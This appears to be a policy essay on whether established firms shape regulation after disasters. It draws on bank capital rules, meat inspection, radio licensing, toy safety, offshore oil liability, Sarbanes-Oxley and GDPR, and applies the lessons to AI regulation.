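The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, sets international standards for the capital banks must hold against losses. Two studies of Basel II, its 2004 standard, reached different conclusions in the same issue of a journal.

In *Transnational regulatory capture*, Young (2012) found from archives and interviews that bank lobbyists had unprecedented access to the negotiations but often failed to influence them. When they succeeded, their influence sometimes made the rules stricter.

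Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, thinks that the largest banks captured the writing of the Basel II capital rules because they arrived first. From 1997 their lobby asked the Basel Committee to let sophisticated banks calculate their own risks with internal models. Smaller banks learned of the idea only from a 2001 draft, when it was "already set in stone", according to an officer of an American community banks' association. One official study estimated that the new rules would cut required capital by up to 26.7% for banks with approved models and raise it by 1.7% for banks on the standard method. On those estimates, a small bank on the standard method could have needed about 39% more capital than a large competitor with approved models for the same loans, if both had started with the same requirement.

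Young and Lall may both be right, because Young's conclusion concerns lobbying over the whole accord, while Lall concentrates on provisions where the large banks succeeded. A few such provisions may be enough to affect competition.

Basel II came before the 2008 crash, so it shows how lobbying works in quiet times, but Lall also follows its successor, Basel III. Public anger after the crash put the elected leaders of the G-20 countries in charge, and they demanded much tougher rules. But after December 2009 the details went back to the Basel Committee's closed meetings, and the economy began to recover. One proposal would limit a bank's total assets relative to its capital. The large banks asked for the limit to be non-binding, and the committee agreed to keep it non-binding until at least 2018. It also set the limit so loosely that a bank could own assets worth 33 times its capital. Community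 banks objected to the large banks' internal models in April 2010, almost a year too late.

The minimum for the highest-quality capital still rose from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The large banks therefore faced stricter rules than before the crisis, but more lenient ones than the G-20 had demanded. Lall infers much of their influence from how closely the final text resembles their requests, but regulators who feared another recession might have softened the rules anyway.

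Financial lobbyists changed their methods after 2008, according to Young (2013), in *Financial industry groups' adaptation to the post‐crisis regulatory environment*. They found it harder to block proposals while officials were drafting them, so they offered self-regulation to influence the agenda and argued about when rules would start rather than what they would contain. The White House accord on AI could influence the agenda in the same way, whatever its signatories intended. *Business lobbying under salience* finds a similar recovery in the dispute over an EU financial transaction tax, where the industry did badly at first and then combined private lobbying with public campaigning.

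### The regulatory sine curve

The law professor John Coffee thinks this rise and fall is typical, and calls it the "regulatory sine curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). A crisis produces a strict law, regulators implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts it back.

His explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, organised groups usually beat large, scattered ones. Suppose a rule is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million people and costs each of ten banks $50 million a year. The public gains $1 billion a year and the banks lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But hardly anyone will spend a day lobbying for $10, while each bank can sensibly spend millions on lobbyists. A crisis makes people angry enough to take part for a while and gives an ambitious politician a reason to organise them,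 but the banks can keep lobbying after the anger passes.

Coffee's leading example is the Dodd-Frank Act, America's main financial reform after 2008. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) contrasts it with the banking and securities laws of the 1930s, which lasted about half a century with little change, while Dodd-Frank began to shrink within a few years. Regulators drafted limits on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them, and Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Europe acted more slowly but saw no similar retreat, which Coffee attributes to its divided politics, because no one party can win control of the EU and repeal its laws.

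But the higher threshold helped banks with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets, while their largest competitors stayed under the rules. Coffee also cites a 2012 law that relieved younger companies of an expensive audit, and he grants that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low. So eroding a rule can correct a mistake and doesn't always entrench the leaders. If Congress passed an AI law with a threshold of 10^25 operations and later raised it to 10^26, smaller developers would gain the most, whereas abolishing the fines instead would help the leaders too.

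Some critics of crisis laws conclude that legislatures should wait until they can think calmly. Coffee's theory implies that waiting also has a drawback, because the industry will have regained its advantage by then.

### Where each theory expects leading firms to do best

After an incident, someone discloses what happened, a legislature may pass a law, an agency writes the detailed rules, and officials enforce them. The table shows the influence that each theory implies for leading firms at each stage.

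| Stage | Quiet politics | Policy windows | Regulatory sine curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | High until the public finds out, then falling | Depends on who has a proposal ready | Falling |
| Legislation | Lowest | Highest, if theirs is the proposal that legislators adopt | Lowest |
| Rule-writing | High, unless attention returns | High only if the law follows their proposal or leaves large gaps | Rising |
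| Enforcement | High, unless attention returns | The theory has little to say | Highest, followed by attempts to amend the law |

The theories differ most on legislation. Quiet politics and the sine curve both imply that leading firms will do badly there, while the policy windows theory implies that they could do better there than anywhere else. The bank studies suggest that rule-writing deserves at least as much attention, since the large banks did best in closed technical meetings. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) still described quiet politics as "alive and well" after a decade of populist anger at business.

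An AI company may have the most power before an incident is disclosed, because the incident can't become a focusing event if nobody outside hears of it. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in and disclosed it before anyone knew that the models responsible were OpenAI's. A victim with weaker security staff might have missed it, leaving OpenAI to decide how much to disclose.

The sine curve may fit AI less well than banking. It describes one large crisis followed by years of quiet, but AI developers disclosed several incidents between July and October 2026. If disclosures continue at this rate, public attention may return while an agency is still writing the rules, or people may get used to the incidents and stop paying attention.

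### What to look for in the next few years

Dodd-Frank passed nearly two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so the lack of a new federal law within five months of the break-in is weak evidence for any of the theories.

Testing quiet politics requires first choosing a measure of public attention, such as polls or Woll's count of newspaper articles. Otherwise a defender of the theory can explain every corporate victory by claiming that the public wasn't paying enough attention. The theory would gain support if lawmakers kept well-publicized provisions, such as a power to block dangerous models, over the companies' objections, while the companies won on obscure ones, such as who counts as an independent auditor. It would also gain support if a new incident during rule-writing made the rules stricter. If leading developers got their way on the best-known provisions when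 coverage was at its peak, that would be evidence against the theory.

The best evidence on the policy-window theory would be the text of a new law. A statute that closely followed a plan written before the incident would support the theory, and the plan's origin would show who benefited. If Congress adopted Anthropic's proposals nearly unchanged, the incident would have strengthened a leading firm, though the law might still be a good one. A revival of SB 1047 would also fit the theory, but it would be a defeat for OpenAI, which lobbied against even the milder SB 53. A law that legislators wrote from scratch over several years would be evidence against the theory.

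Coffee's sine curve theory predicts that a strict law will pass fairly soon after a disaster, followed by missed deadlines, few penalties and a narrower scope as news attention fades. If no strict law ever passes, the view that companies mostly prevent regulation would explain more. A law that kept its force through several quiet years would also count against Coffee's theory, particularly in the United States, where he expects regulation to weaken fastest. Changes to thresholds and exemptions are the ones that matter for competition, because they determine whether a weaker law frees the leading firms or their challengers.

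## Past disasters after which established firms helped write the rules

Large firms outside banking have also fought over the details of a law after a crisis. In four American cases, involving meat, radio, toys and oil, established firms or agencies helped decide how the rules would change after a disaster or scandal. They got much of what they wanted each time, but the company at fault didn't always benefit, and smaller competitors sometimes coped better than they had feared.

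### Meat inspection in 1906

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair, a socialist writer, published *The Jungle*, a novel about workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants. He hoped readers would pity the workers, but they worried more about their own food, because the novel described rats crawling on the meat and inspectors overlooking diseased animals. Meat sales fell. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two officials to Chicago, and on 4 June he gave Congress their report, *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906), and asked for "drastic and thoroughgoing" federal inspection.

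The public blamed the "Beef Trust", a nickname for the largest Chicago packers, such as Armour, Swift and Morris. Two of Roosevelt's officials, neither of whom knew the trade, reported rotten wooden tables and workers who spat on floors where they put meat. According to the economist Patrick Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024), the Agriculture Department's investigators accused Sinclair of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact". But they were also defending the department's inspectors.

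Many small slaughterhouses were probably worse. Farrington reports in *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection* that Indiana's board of health visited 327 slaughterhouses without federal inspection and found that only 23 met its standards. Farrington was a senior official in the federal inspection bureau and wanted more inspection, so he had a reason to choose bad examples, but these figures came from the state.

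The large packers had wanted some federal inspection since the 1880s. European countries had begun to ban American pork, and Newman reports that meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. A government stamp could help reopen those markets, and Congress created an inspection system in 1891. By 1904 it covered 73% of the animals that the four largest packers slaughtered. It missed most smaller packers, so they did not lose money when an inspector condemned a sick animal. The historian Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), argues that the large packers wanted to end this disadvantage and were "warm friends of regulation".

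But the large packers opposed two parts of the bill that Senator Albert Beveridge introduced in May 1906. One would have made packers pay for inspection. The other would have made them put dates on canned meat, which they feared would stop people from buying older cans that were still good. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the large packers in Congress, said the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also objected to letting the agriculture secretary bring in outsiders to judge what was sanitary. The Cry Wolf Project's *Meat Inspection Act of 1906* quotes his complaint that the bill would put the business in the hands of "theorists, chemists, sociologists, etc."

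The packers had allies among livestock producers, who sold them animals. The Oregonian (1906) reported in June that members of Congress with interests in stock-raising had begun campaigning to weaken Beveridge's measure, and that one dispute was over who should pay.

Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act on 30 June. It gave inspectors authority over sanitation and processed meat as well as live animals and carcasses. The packers won on both of their main objections, so the public would pay for inspection and cans would not need dates. Congress set aside $3 million a year for the work, up from a previous peak of $800,000.

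The packers lost on a third point, court review of inspectors' decisions. Legal History Blog's *Newman on Progressive-Era Meat Inspection* (2018) recounts that a House committee added a right to challenge those decisions in federal court at the request of the packers' lawyer, who complained that otherwise the government would be "deciding its own case all the way through". Opponents replied that judges would have to re-examine the facts of each dispute, which would cripple the inspection service. The New York Times called the clause "a trick, a sham", Roosevelt opposed it, and Congress removed it. Procedural clauses seldom attract so much attention, and the packers might well have kept this one if the public had been paying less.

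### Whether the large packers gained

Newman agrees with Kolko that the large packers ended up with a law that suited them, but disputes how they got it. In his account, they faced a hostile bill from Senator Beveridge, who wanted publicity, and changed it until it did them more good than harm. He says they never campaigned for a government-run cartel. The order of events supports Newman, because Beveridge drafted the bill with the agriculture secretary before the packers proposed their amendments. But Kolko reports the same order, and both men describe much the same demands. They disagree mainly about whether a company that changes a bill in its favor should count as the bill's sponsor when it didn't ask for the bill.

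Newman and Kolko both had reasons to think badly of a law that others regarded as a triumph of reform. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which promotes free markets, and Kolko was a left-wing critic of big business. Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, who also favor free markets, call Kolko's evidence "surprisingly weak" in *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, although they had to withdraw an accusation that he had doctored a quotation.

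Small firms had also used health fears against large ones. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that inspectors see animals alive before their meat could be sold in the state, which would have shut out beef slaughtered in Chicago. Gary Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* traces the 1891 inspection law partly to the worries of local slaughterhouses that were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef.

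It is harder to tell how many small packers the 1906 law hurt. Newman writes that the number of packers selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. His sources include a trade journal's report of testimony by packers, who were explaining why meat had become expensive and had reason to blame the law. Farrington gives official figures for the number of plants under federal inspection, which rose from 163 to 708 in the law's first year. But any plant that sold across state lines now had to have an inspector, so the rise doesn't mean that small packers prospered.

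Kolko also reports that the number of companies in the industry grew by 52% between 1899 and 1909, so the law can't have closed most small packers in its first three years. Some may have stopped selling across state lines, where the law applied, and kept their local customers. That would still be a loss, but a smaller one than Newman's figures suggest.

Free inspection could still exclude small firms, because there were too few inspectors. If the department decided that a plant was too small to "warrant the expense of an inspector", the plant had to stop selling across state lines. Legal History Blog describes a later case in Maryland, where some packers brought their plants up to standard but could not get an inspector until three months after a senator took up their case. At the time, about 600 inspectors worked at the four biggest companies. A compulsory AI test, even a free one, could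 exclude small developers in the same way if the government had too few testers.

The large packers' gains lasted about a decade. They handled 60% of federally inspected slaughter in 1908, 69% in 1919 and 58% in 1929, according to Newman. If inspection cost about the same for each animal, their share of the inspections was worth roughly $1.3 million a year at the 1907 level of spending. Armour's profits rose from 6% of its net worth in 1906 to more than 9% in 1910. But the First World War enormously increased demand for the large packers' meat, so the law explains only part of their growth. The law also did not protect Chicago when refrigerated trucks later made it practical to slaughter animals closer to the farm.

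The large packers therefore influenced the law and probably gained from it, but it counts as regulatory capture only if the public also lost. Newman thinks the public did lose, because inspectors condemned meat that would have been safe once cooked, and the industry estimated that the law raised meat prices by about a quarter. Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, describe a much more favourable history by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, which credits the inspection bureau with eradicating animal diseases and improving human health.

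### The Titanic and the Radio Act of 1912

The *Titanic* struck an iceberg on the night of 14 April 1912 and sank early the next morning, killing about 1,500 people. It had lifeboat places for only about half of those on board. Another ship, the *Californian*, had stopped nearby for the night, but its only wireless operator had gone to bed and did not hear the distress calls. The *Carpathia* came to the rescue from farther away because its operator happened to still be listening.

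Most of the blame for the sinking of the *Titanic* belonged to the people who sailed the ship fast through an area with ice, and to British rules that had not kept up with the size of new ships. In the United States, many people also blamed amateur radio operators. They were mostly boys and young men with homemade transmitters, who needed no licence and could use any wavelength. After the sinking, newspapers printed a false report that everyone was safe and that another ship was towing the *Titanic* to Halifax. Critics accused amateurs of inventing the report, or of causing so much interference that nobody could get reliable news. The report may just as well have come from professional operators who garbled or combined real messages. Either way, amateurs had nothing to do with the deaths.

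For years the Navy had wanted to restrict amateurs, complaining that they drowned out official messages and that some sent fake orders to its ships. Commercial operators, the largest of which was the American branch of Marconi, also stood to gain from less interference. But Marconi didn't want to be required to exchange ordinary messages with ships that used a competitor's equipment, which it had long refused to do. An international treaty of 1906 prohibited such refusals, and the Senate had approved the treaty shortly before the *Titanic* sank. The United States would therefore have needed a radio law even without the disaster.

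In July, Congress required larger passenger ships to carry two wireless operators and keep a constant watch, a sensible response to what had gone wrong on the *Californian*. The Radio Act followed in August. It required a licence for every transmitting station and operator, and obliged coastal stations to exchange messages with ships whatever equipment the ships used. It also reserved most wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres for the government, limited amateurs' power and confined them to wavelengths of 200 metres or less.

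A radio wave's frequency is the speed of light divided by its wavelength, so 200 metres corresponds to

300,000,000 ÷ 200 = 1,500,000 cycles a second

Engineers at the time thought waves this short were nearly useless over long distances, so the law gave amateurs the part of the spectrum nobody else wanted.

The Navy gained the most. Marconi got less interference but had to exchange messages with ships that used its competitors' equipment. Marconi dominated American ship radio afterwards, but mainly because it had won a patent case against its largest competitor, United Wireless, and taken over that company's stations in the same year.

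The amateurs lost range but survived, and several thousand had licences by 1917. Officials had no general power to refuse a licence to a qualified applicant, as a federal court confirmed in 1923. In the early 1920s amateurs discovered that short waves could cross the Atlantic with very little power, and companies and governments then wanted those wavelengths too.

The 1912 radio rules probably did the public little harm, since stations that share a wavelength block one another and a ship in distress needs a clear channel. But the disaster was a poor argument for the 200-metre limit, which would not have saved anyone on the *Titanic*. The Navy had asked for the limit before the sinking and got it because the public was angry about the disaster.

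Supporters of open-weight models might recognise the amateurs' position. A large, scattered group was using a new technology for free, established users found this inconvenient, and a disaster the amateurs had not caused made it easier to restrict them. The amateurs' later discoveries are also a warning that officials can misjudge which uses of a technology will be valuable.

Radio rules were easier to enforce than rules on released AI models would be. A transmitter has to send out a signal to work, so an inspector can trace it, and the Radio Act allowed the government to seize the equipment of unlicensed stations. A government that allowed too much amateur radio could reverse that decision the next year, but once people have copied a dangerous model's weights, officials can't find and delete every copy. This makes caution before release more reasonable than it was for radio, and rules that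 apply after release much less useful.

The rule was originally needed because stations on the same wavelength interfere with each other. That reason doesn't apply to open weights either, since people can run copies of a model without interfering with each other's use. A limit on open weights has to be justified by what people might do with them.

### The toy recalls of 2007

In August 2007 Mattel, the largest American toymaker, recalled about 1.5 million Fisher-Price toys because their paint might contain too much lead, which can damage children's brains. Less than two weeks later it recalled about 18 million toys with small, powerful magnets. If the magnets came loose and a child swallowed more than one, they could attract each other through the walls of the intestine and tear it. Other companies also recalled toys that year, including 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys.

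Many Americans blamed Chinese factories. They were partly right about the lead paint, since some of Mattel's suppliers had used paint the company had not approved, though Mattel was responsible for checking. The magnet problem came from Mattel's own designs. In September one of its executives apologised in Beijing and admitted that most of the recalled toys had a design flaw that was not the factories' fault. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for toys, had about 400 employees, fewer than half as many as in 1980.

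In September 2007 the large toymakers' trade association asked the federal government to require safety testing for every toy sold in the United States. Its members were losing customers' trust just before Christmas, and many of them already tested their toys. Consumer groups wanted more, including much lower limits on lead and testing by laboratories that manufacturers did not own.

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in the summer of 2008, with only one vote against it in the House. The act limited lead in every part of a children's product, not just the paint, and generally required an outside laboratory to test each product before sale. But a manufacturer's own laboratory could qualify if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that managers could not influence its results. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories.

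Mattel, whose recalls had done most to bring about the law, could test many of its own toys, while a carpenter who made wooden trains had to pay an outside laboratory. Mattel clearly benefited from this exception, but it is less clear that the company caused it. A legislature might reasonably accept a good laboratory with proper safeguards, whoever owns it.

Small toymakers would have had a problem even without the exception, because a test costs about the same for a design that sells 200 copies as for one that sells a million. A $1,000 test would add $5 to the cost of each toy in the first case and a tenth of a cent in the second. Makers of handmade toys formed an alliance to campaign for changes, and Selecta, a German maker of wooden toys, stopped selling in the United States. Charity shops took children's goods off their shelves, and librarians worried about lead in the ink of old children's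 books. The commission repeatedly postponed enforcement of some of the testing rules, which kept many small firms in business. A severe recession began at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how many closures the law caused.

Congress gave small toymakers some relief in August 2011, seven months after it enacted a food-safety law with an exemption for small farms. The relief applied to manufacturers with no more than $1 million in annual revenue from consumer products, and only for products they made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer a year. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to either find a cheaper way for these firms to test such products or exempt the firms from outside testing. They still had to meet the same safety limits and get outside tests for the most serious hazards, including those from lead paint, cribs and small parts that a child could choke on. The 2011 law also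 exempted ordinary books and most second-hand goods from the limits on lead content.

A firm that made 7,500 copies of a toy would pay about 13 cents per copy for a $1,000 test, which it could probably afford. The small-batch rules mainly helped the firms that needed relief, but they came three years late, and by then Selecta's customers had found other toys. The rules did not help a toymaker with $1.2 million in revenue, however few copies of each toy it made.

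Mattel paid $12 million to a group of states in 2008 and a federal penalty of $2.3 million in 2009. Together, the payments were roughly a quarter of one per cent of its annual sales of about $6 billion. The recalls cost it more. The law probably made children safer, so as a whole it is a poor example of capture. Its testing rules are a better example, at least until 2011, because they imposed heavy costs on small firms whose products had seldom been the problem.

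### Deepwater Horizon and the liability cap

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well on the seabed for 87 days. BP operated the well and was its main owner, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement that failed to seal the well. In 2014 a federal judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

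American law required a company to pay the full cost of cleaning up an offshore spill, but capped its liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP said early on that it would not rely on the cap, and in June it agreed to set up a $20 billion fund for claims. The cap still mattered because the next spill might involve a company less able or less willing to pay.

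Democratic senators proposed raising the liability cap to $10 billion, and later abolishing it. Smaller oil companies replied that they could not insure themselves against such a sum and would have to leave the Gulf to BP, ExxonMobil and a few others. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska, used this argument in May when she blocked a quick vote on the bill. The American Petroleum Institute, whose members included the largest companies, also opposed unlimited liability, and those companies gave no public sign of wanting to use the bill to push smaller rivals out of the Gulf.

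The independents' argument was partly right. Suppose a driller worth $500 million causes $10 billion of damage. Without a liability cap, it loses the $500 million, and the victims or taxpayers bear the other $9.5 billion. Unlimited liability therefore deters a small company less than a large one, which has more to lose. It would push small drillers out mainly if the government, banks or business partners also required proof that they could pay for damage. If a driller can afford to operate only because others would pay for its accidents, the public may be better off without it.

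This is also a problem for David Sacks's proposal to discipline AI developers through product liability. A start-up with few assets could release a risky model knowing it could never pay for a catastrophe. Requiring it to buy insurance would bring back the compliance cost Sacks wants to avoid.

The House voted narrowly in July 2010 to abolish the cap, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The cap stayed at $75 million until the end of 2014, when the government raised it to about $134 million to account for inflation. Regulators did more than Congress, stopping deepwater drilling for several months and then bringing in stricter rules on well design, equipment and safety management.

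Regulators also required deepwater drillers to show that they could get equipment to contain a blowout. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had announced in July 2010 that they would spend $1 billion on a shared company to provide it, and BP joined them later. If theirs had been the only such system, every independent oil company would have had to rent it from its largest competitors, who could have charged a high price or been slow to reply.

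The majors' system was useful to them, but smaller drillers could get permits without it. Helix, a contractor whose ships had worked on the BP spill, offered them a system of its own. In February 2011, Noble Energy, an independent that had signed up with Helix, became the first company to get a permit for a new deepwater well of the kind the government had halted.

BP did not gain from any of this. The spill cost it more than $60 billion, and the government barred it from new federal contracts for over a year. The independents and BP's largest competitors kept their low liability cap. Gulf residents had much the same legal protection against a careless company as before, although the new drilling rules may have made another spill less likely.

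### Comparing the cases

| Case | Mainly at fault | What established interests wanted | What they got | What happened to smaller parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, 1906 | Large packers, along with many small slaughterhouses | Wider inspection at public expense, no dates on cans, and appeals to the courts | Everything except the appeals | Some lost their trade with other states |
| Radio, 1912 | The ship's operators and outdated lifeboat rules | Amateurs off the Navy's wavelengths | What they wanted | Amateurs lost range but survived |
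| Toys, 2007 | Mattel and some of its suppliers | Compulsory testing | Compulsory testing, with approval for Mattel's own laboratories | High testing costs, then partial relief in 2011 |
| Oil, 2010 | BP, Transocean and Halliburton | No large rise in liability | The cap stayed, but drilling rules became stricter | Independents stayed in the Gulf |

The packers and the toymakers accepted regulation in principle and focused on who would pay for it or carry it out. Both were already doing much of what the law would require. Inspectors were examining most of the largest packers' animals by 1904, and Mattel had laboratories before Congress required testing. OpenAI was in a similar position when it asked California to extend SB 53.

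A smaller firm's chances often depended on whether it could get something scarce that the rules required, such as a meat inspector, an affordable laboratory or containment equipment. Helix competed with the majors to supply containment equipment to independent drillers. For small butchers, Farrington proposed shared, city-built slaughterhouses with good machinery, where one inspector could watch many butchers at once. He warned that without such competition the large packers would come to control the meat supply. Legislators who want to test AI models without excluding small developers could learn from both approaches.

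A firm at fault for a disaster can gain from the rules that follow, but only if the disaster doesn't cost it too much. The large meatpackers gained for about a decade despite *The Jungle*. Mattel gained an advantage over small toymakers, though probably not enough to make up for the recalls. BP lost far more than it could have gained from any new rule. The July break-in did little measurable damage, so OpenAI's position is more like Mattel's than BP's. After a more destructive incident, OpenAI's competitors would be better placed to profit from new rules than OpenAI would.

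The *Titanic* differs from the other cases because those who gained most were not at fault. The Navy had no part in the disaster and already had a list of complaints. After an AI incident, those who gain most might similarly be an intelligence agency that has long wanted access to the companies' models, or a competitor with a clean record.

This section covers only disasters after which established firms helped shape the rules, so it can't show how often such firms benefit from a disaster. Other disasters turned out differently. After a fire killed 146 workers at New York's Triangle Shirtwaist factory in 1911, reformers and trade unionists did much of the work on the state's new factory laws. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put new burdens on large and small companies alike.

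All four cases are also American, and people still write about them partly because someone has accused a large firm or an agency of exploiting the disaster. Disasters that led to fair, uncontroversial laws are less likely to have books written about them. To measure how often established firms gain, a researcher would need to list disasters in several industries before looking at how each resulting law affected large and small firms.

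## Do safety rules drive out smaller competitors?

Histories of a few disasters can't show how often rules hurt small firms. Statistical studies of thousands of firms are better evidence, but people who cite them tend to treat three separate claims as one: that a rule costs small firms more per dollar earned than large ones, that it leaves fewer firms in the market, and that it makes the public worse off. David Sacks's complaint that start-ups can't afford AI rules is about cost, so it doesn't settle whether start-ups would close or whether the public would be worse off.

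### Sarbanes-Oxley and small public companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Companies complained most about Section 404, which requires managers to report on their company's internal controls, such as who has to approve a payment, and requires an outside auditor to check those controls. It applied first to companies with a public float (the market value of shares not owned by insiders) of at least $75 million. Smaller companies got repeated extensions.

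The cutoff created something close to an experiment, because companies with floats of $74 million and $76 million differ little apart from Section 404. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this cutoff and a second one, at $700 million, below which foreign companies could delay the auditor's check. He concluded that Section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously, imposed real costs, and on balance reduced the market value of small firms. An earlier draft found that audit fees had "effectively doubled", according to Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley*. The main weakness is that market value reflects only what a company's own shareholders gain and lose, while honest accounts also benefit lenders, employees and people who invest in other companies.

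Comparing companies just above and below the cutoff may also understate the cost. Ettredge and two co-authors found that audit fees rose even at companies too small for Section 404 to cover, according to the University of Kansas' *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation*. The law and the scandals had increased demand for auditors, and exempt companies had to hire from the same audit firms as covered companies.

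The claim about cost is well supported. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* found that small companies already paid disproportionately more for audits before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that the gap widened afterwards. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of 120 papers, also found that the direct costs fell disproportionately on smaller companies, though costs declined over time.

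The evidence that companies left the market is weaker. One test is whether public companies were sold to private buyers, since those sales take them off the stock market. In the year after the act, small American companies became more likely to sell to private buyers, relative to similar sales abroad, while larger companies showed little change. Foreign stock markets are an imperfect comparison, because they had their own ups and downs. RAND also notes that some of the small firms that left public markets had other reasons to go. More importantly, a company that leaves the stock market still sells its products, so its competitors gain only if it now finds it harder to raise money.

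*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates the cost of American disclosure and governance rules from companies' attempts to avoid them. Several of these rules start to apply when a company's public float, the value of its shares held by outside investors, passes a threshold, and an unusual number of companies sit just below these thresholds. The more growth companies give up to stay there, the more the rules must cost them. By this method, the rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value, or about $20 million for a company worth $500 million. The estimate depends on the assumption that companies cluster below the thresholds to avoid these particular rules.

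That is a large cost, but Ewens and colleagues found that rising regulatory costs explain only a small fraction of the fall in the number of American public companies. They also found that the rules affected private companies' decisions to go public more than public companies' decisions to go private. If this is typical, rules keep new firms out more than they drive existing ones out, so counting closures will miss most of the effect.

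In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted companies below the $75 million cutoff from the auditor's check. It also ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to study relief for companies with floats of up to $250 million (Posner, 2011, *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float*). The commission's staff advised against fully exempting that group.

Small-firm exemptions can encourage companies to stay small. While the extensions lasted, some companies kept their float under $75 million by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and even announcing more bad news. Exempt companies may also do worse at whatever the rule was meant to improve. *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* compares the quality of financial reports at exempt and covered companies before and after Sarbanes-Oxley. Quality deteriorated significantly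 at the exempt companies but not at the covered ones, even when the covered group was limited to small companies. The researchers thought the permanent exemption might have been premature, but they didn't estimate what the audits would have cost, so the study doesn't show whether Congress was wrong to grant it.

### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Because it did not follow a single disaster like Enron's collapse, it helps show whether rules hurt small firms even when lawmakers aren't responding to a crisis.

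In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with advertisements, videos and visitor counts. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained the most relative to other vendors.

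Concentration can rise without any firm closing. The usual index adds up the squares of the firms' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²

Suppose one vendor serves 400 websites and six others serve 100 each, so that H is 0.22. If each small vendor loses a quarter of its customers, the total number of links falls by 15% and H rises by 22%, to about 0.27. All seven vendors are still in business, although the small ones may not last long with 75 websites each.

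Three quarters of the drop in vendor use came within two days of the deadline, so the law probably caused it. By the end of 2018 vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels overall, and only advertising, the category that regulators criticised most, was still more concentrated, by 6.3%. It is harder to tell how long the law's effect lasted, because vendor use had been growing for years and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show how much it would have grown without the law. They also couldn't observe prices, so they don't know whether Google and Facebook used their larger share to charge more. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they saw little risk.

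The websites themselves chose the large vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a business may prefer a large supplier because it offers a better product or because it seems more likely to comply with the law. A small vendor can therefore lose customers even if it complies perfectly and cheaply. In July 2026, officials discussed raising legal doubts about Chinese AI models. Such doubts could drive customers away from those models in the same way.

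The largest estimates of harm come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so few users are likely to have missed them.

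The missing new apps matter more because nobody can tell in advance which app will succeed. The law seems to have stopped good and bad apps about equally. If it had discouraged only apps that would have failed anyway, total use of new apps would hardly have changed. Instead, total use of apps launched after the law, relative to the number of Android users, was 45.3% lower than for earlier launches, almost the same as the fall in the number of launches. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the value consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32%.

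The estimate of exits is doubtful. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google announced minimum technical standards in December 2017 and then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 100,000 apps disappeared in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, and the number of apps in Apple's store barely changed that spring. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies but thought the changes came too early or too late to explain the exits.

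Either the law or Google's own removals could explain much of their other evidence. The apps that disappeared had received fewer updates, but that would also be expected if Google was deleting outdated apps. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%), but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. In the year after the law, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, so either the law affected developers everywhere or something else caused the exits.

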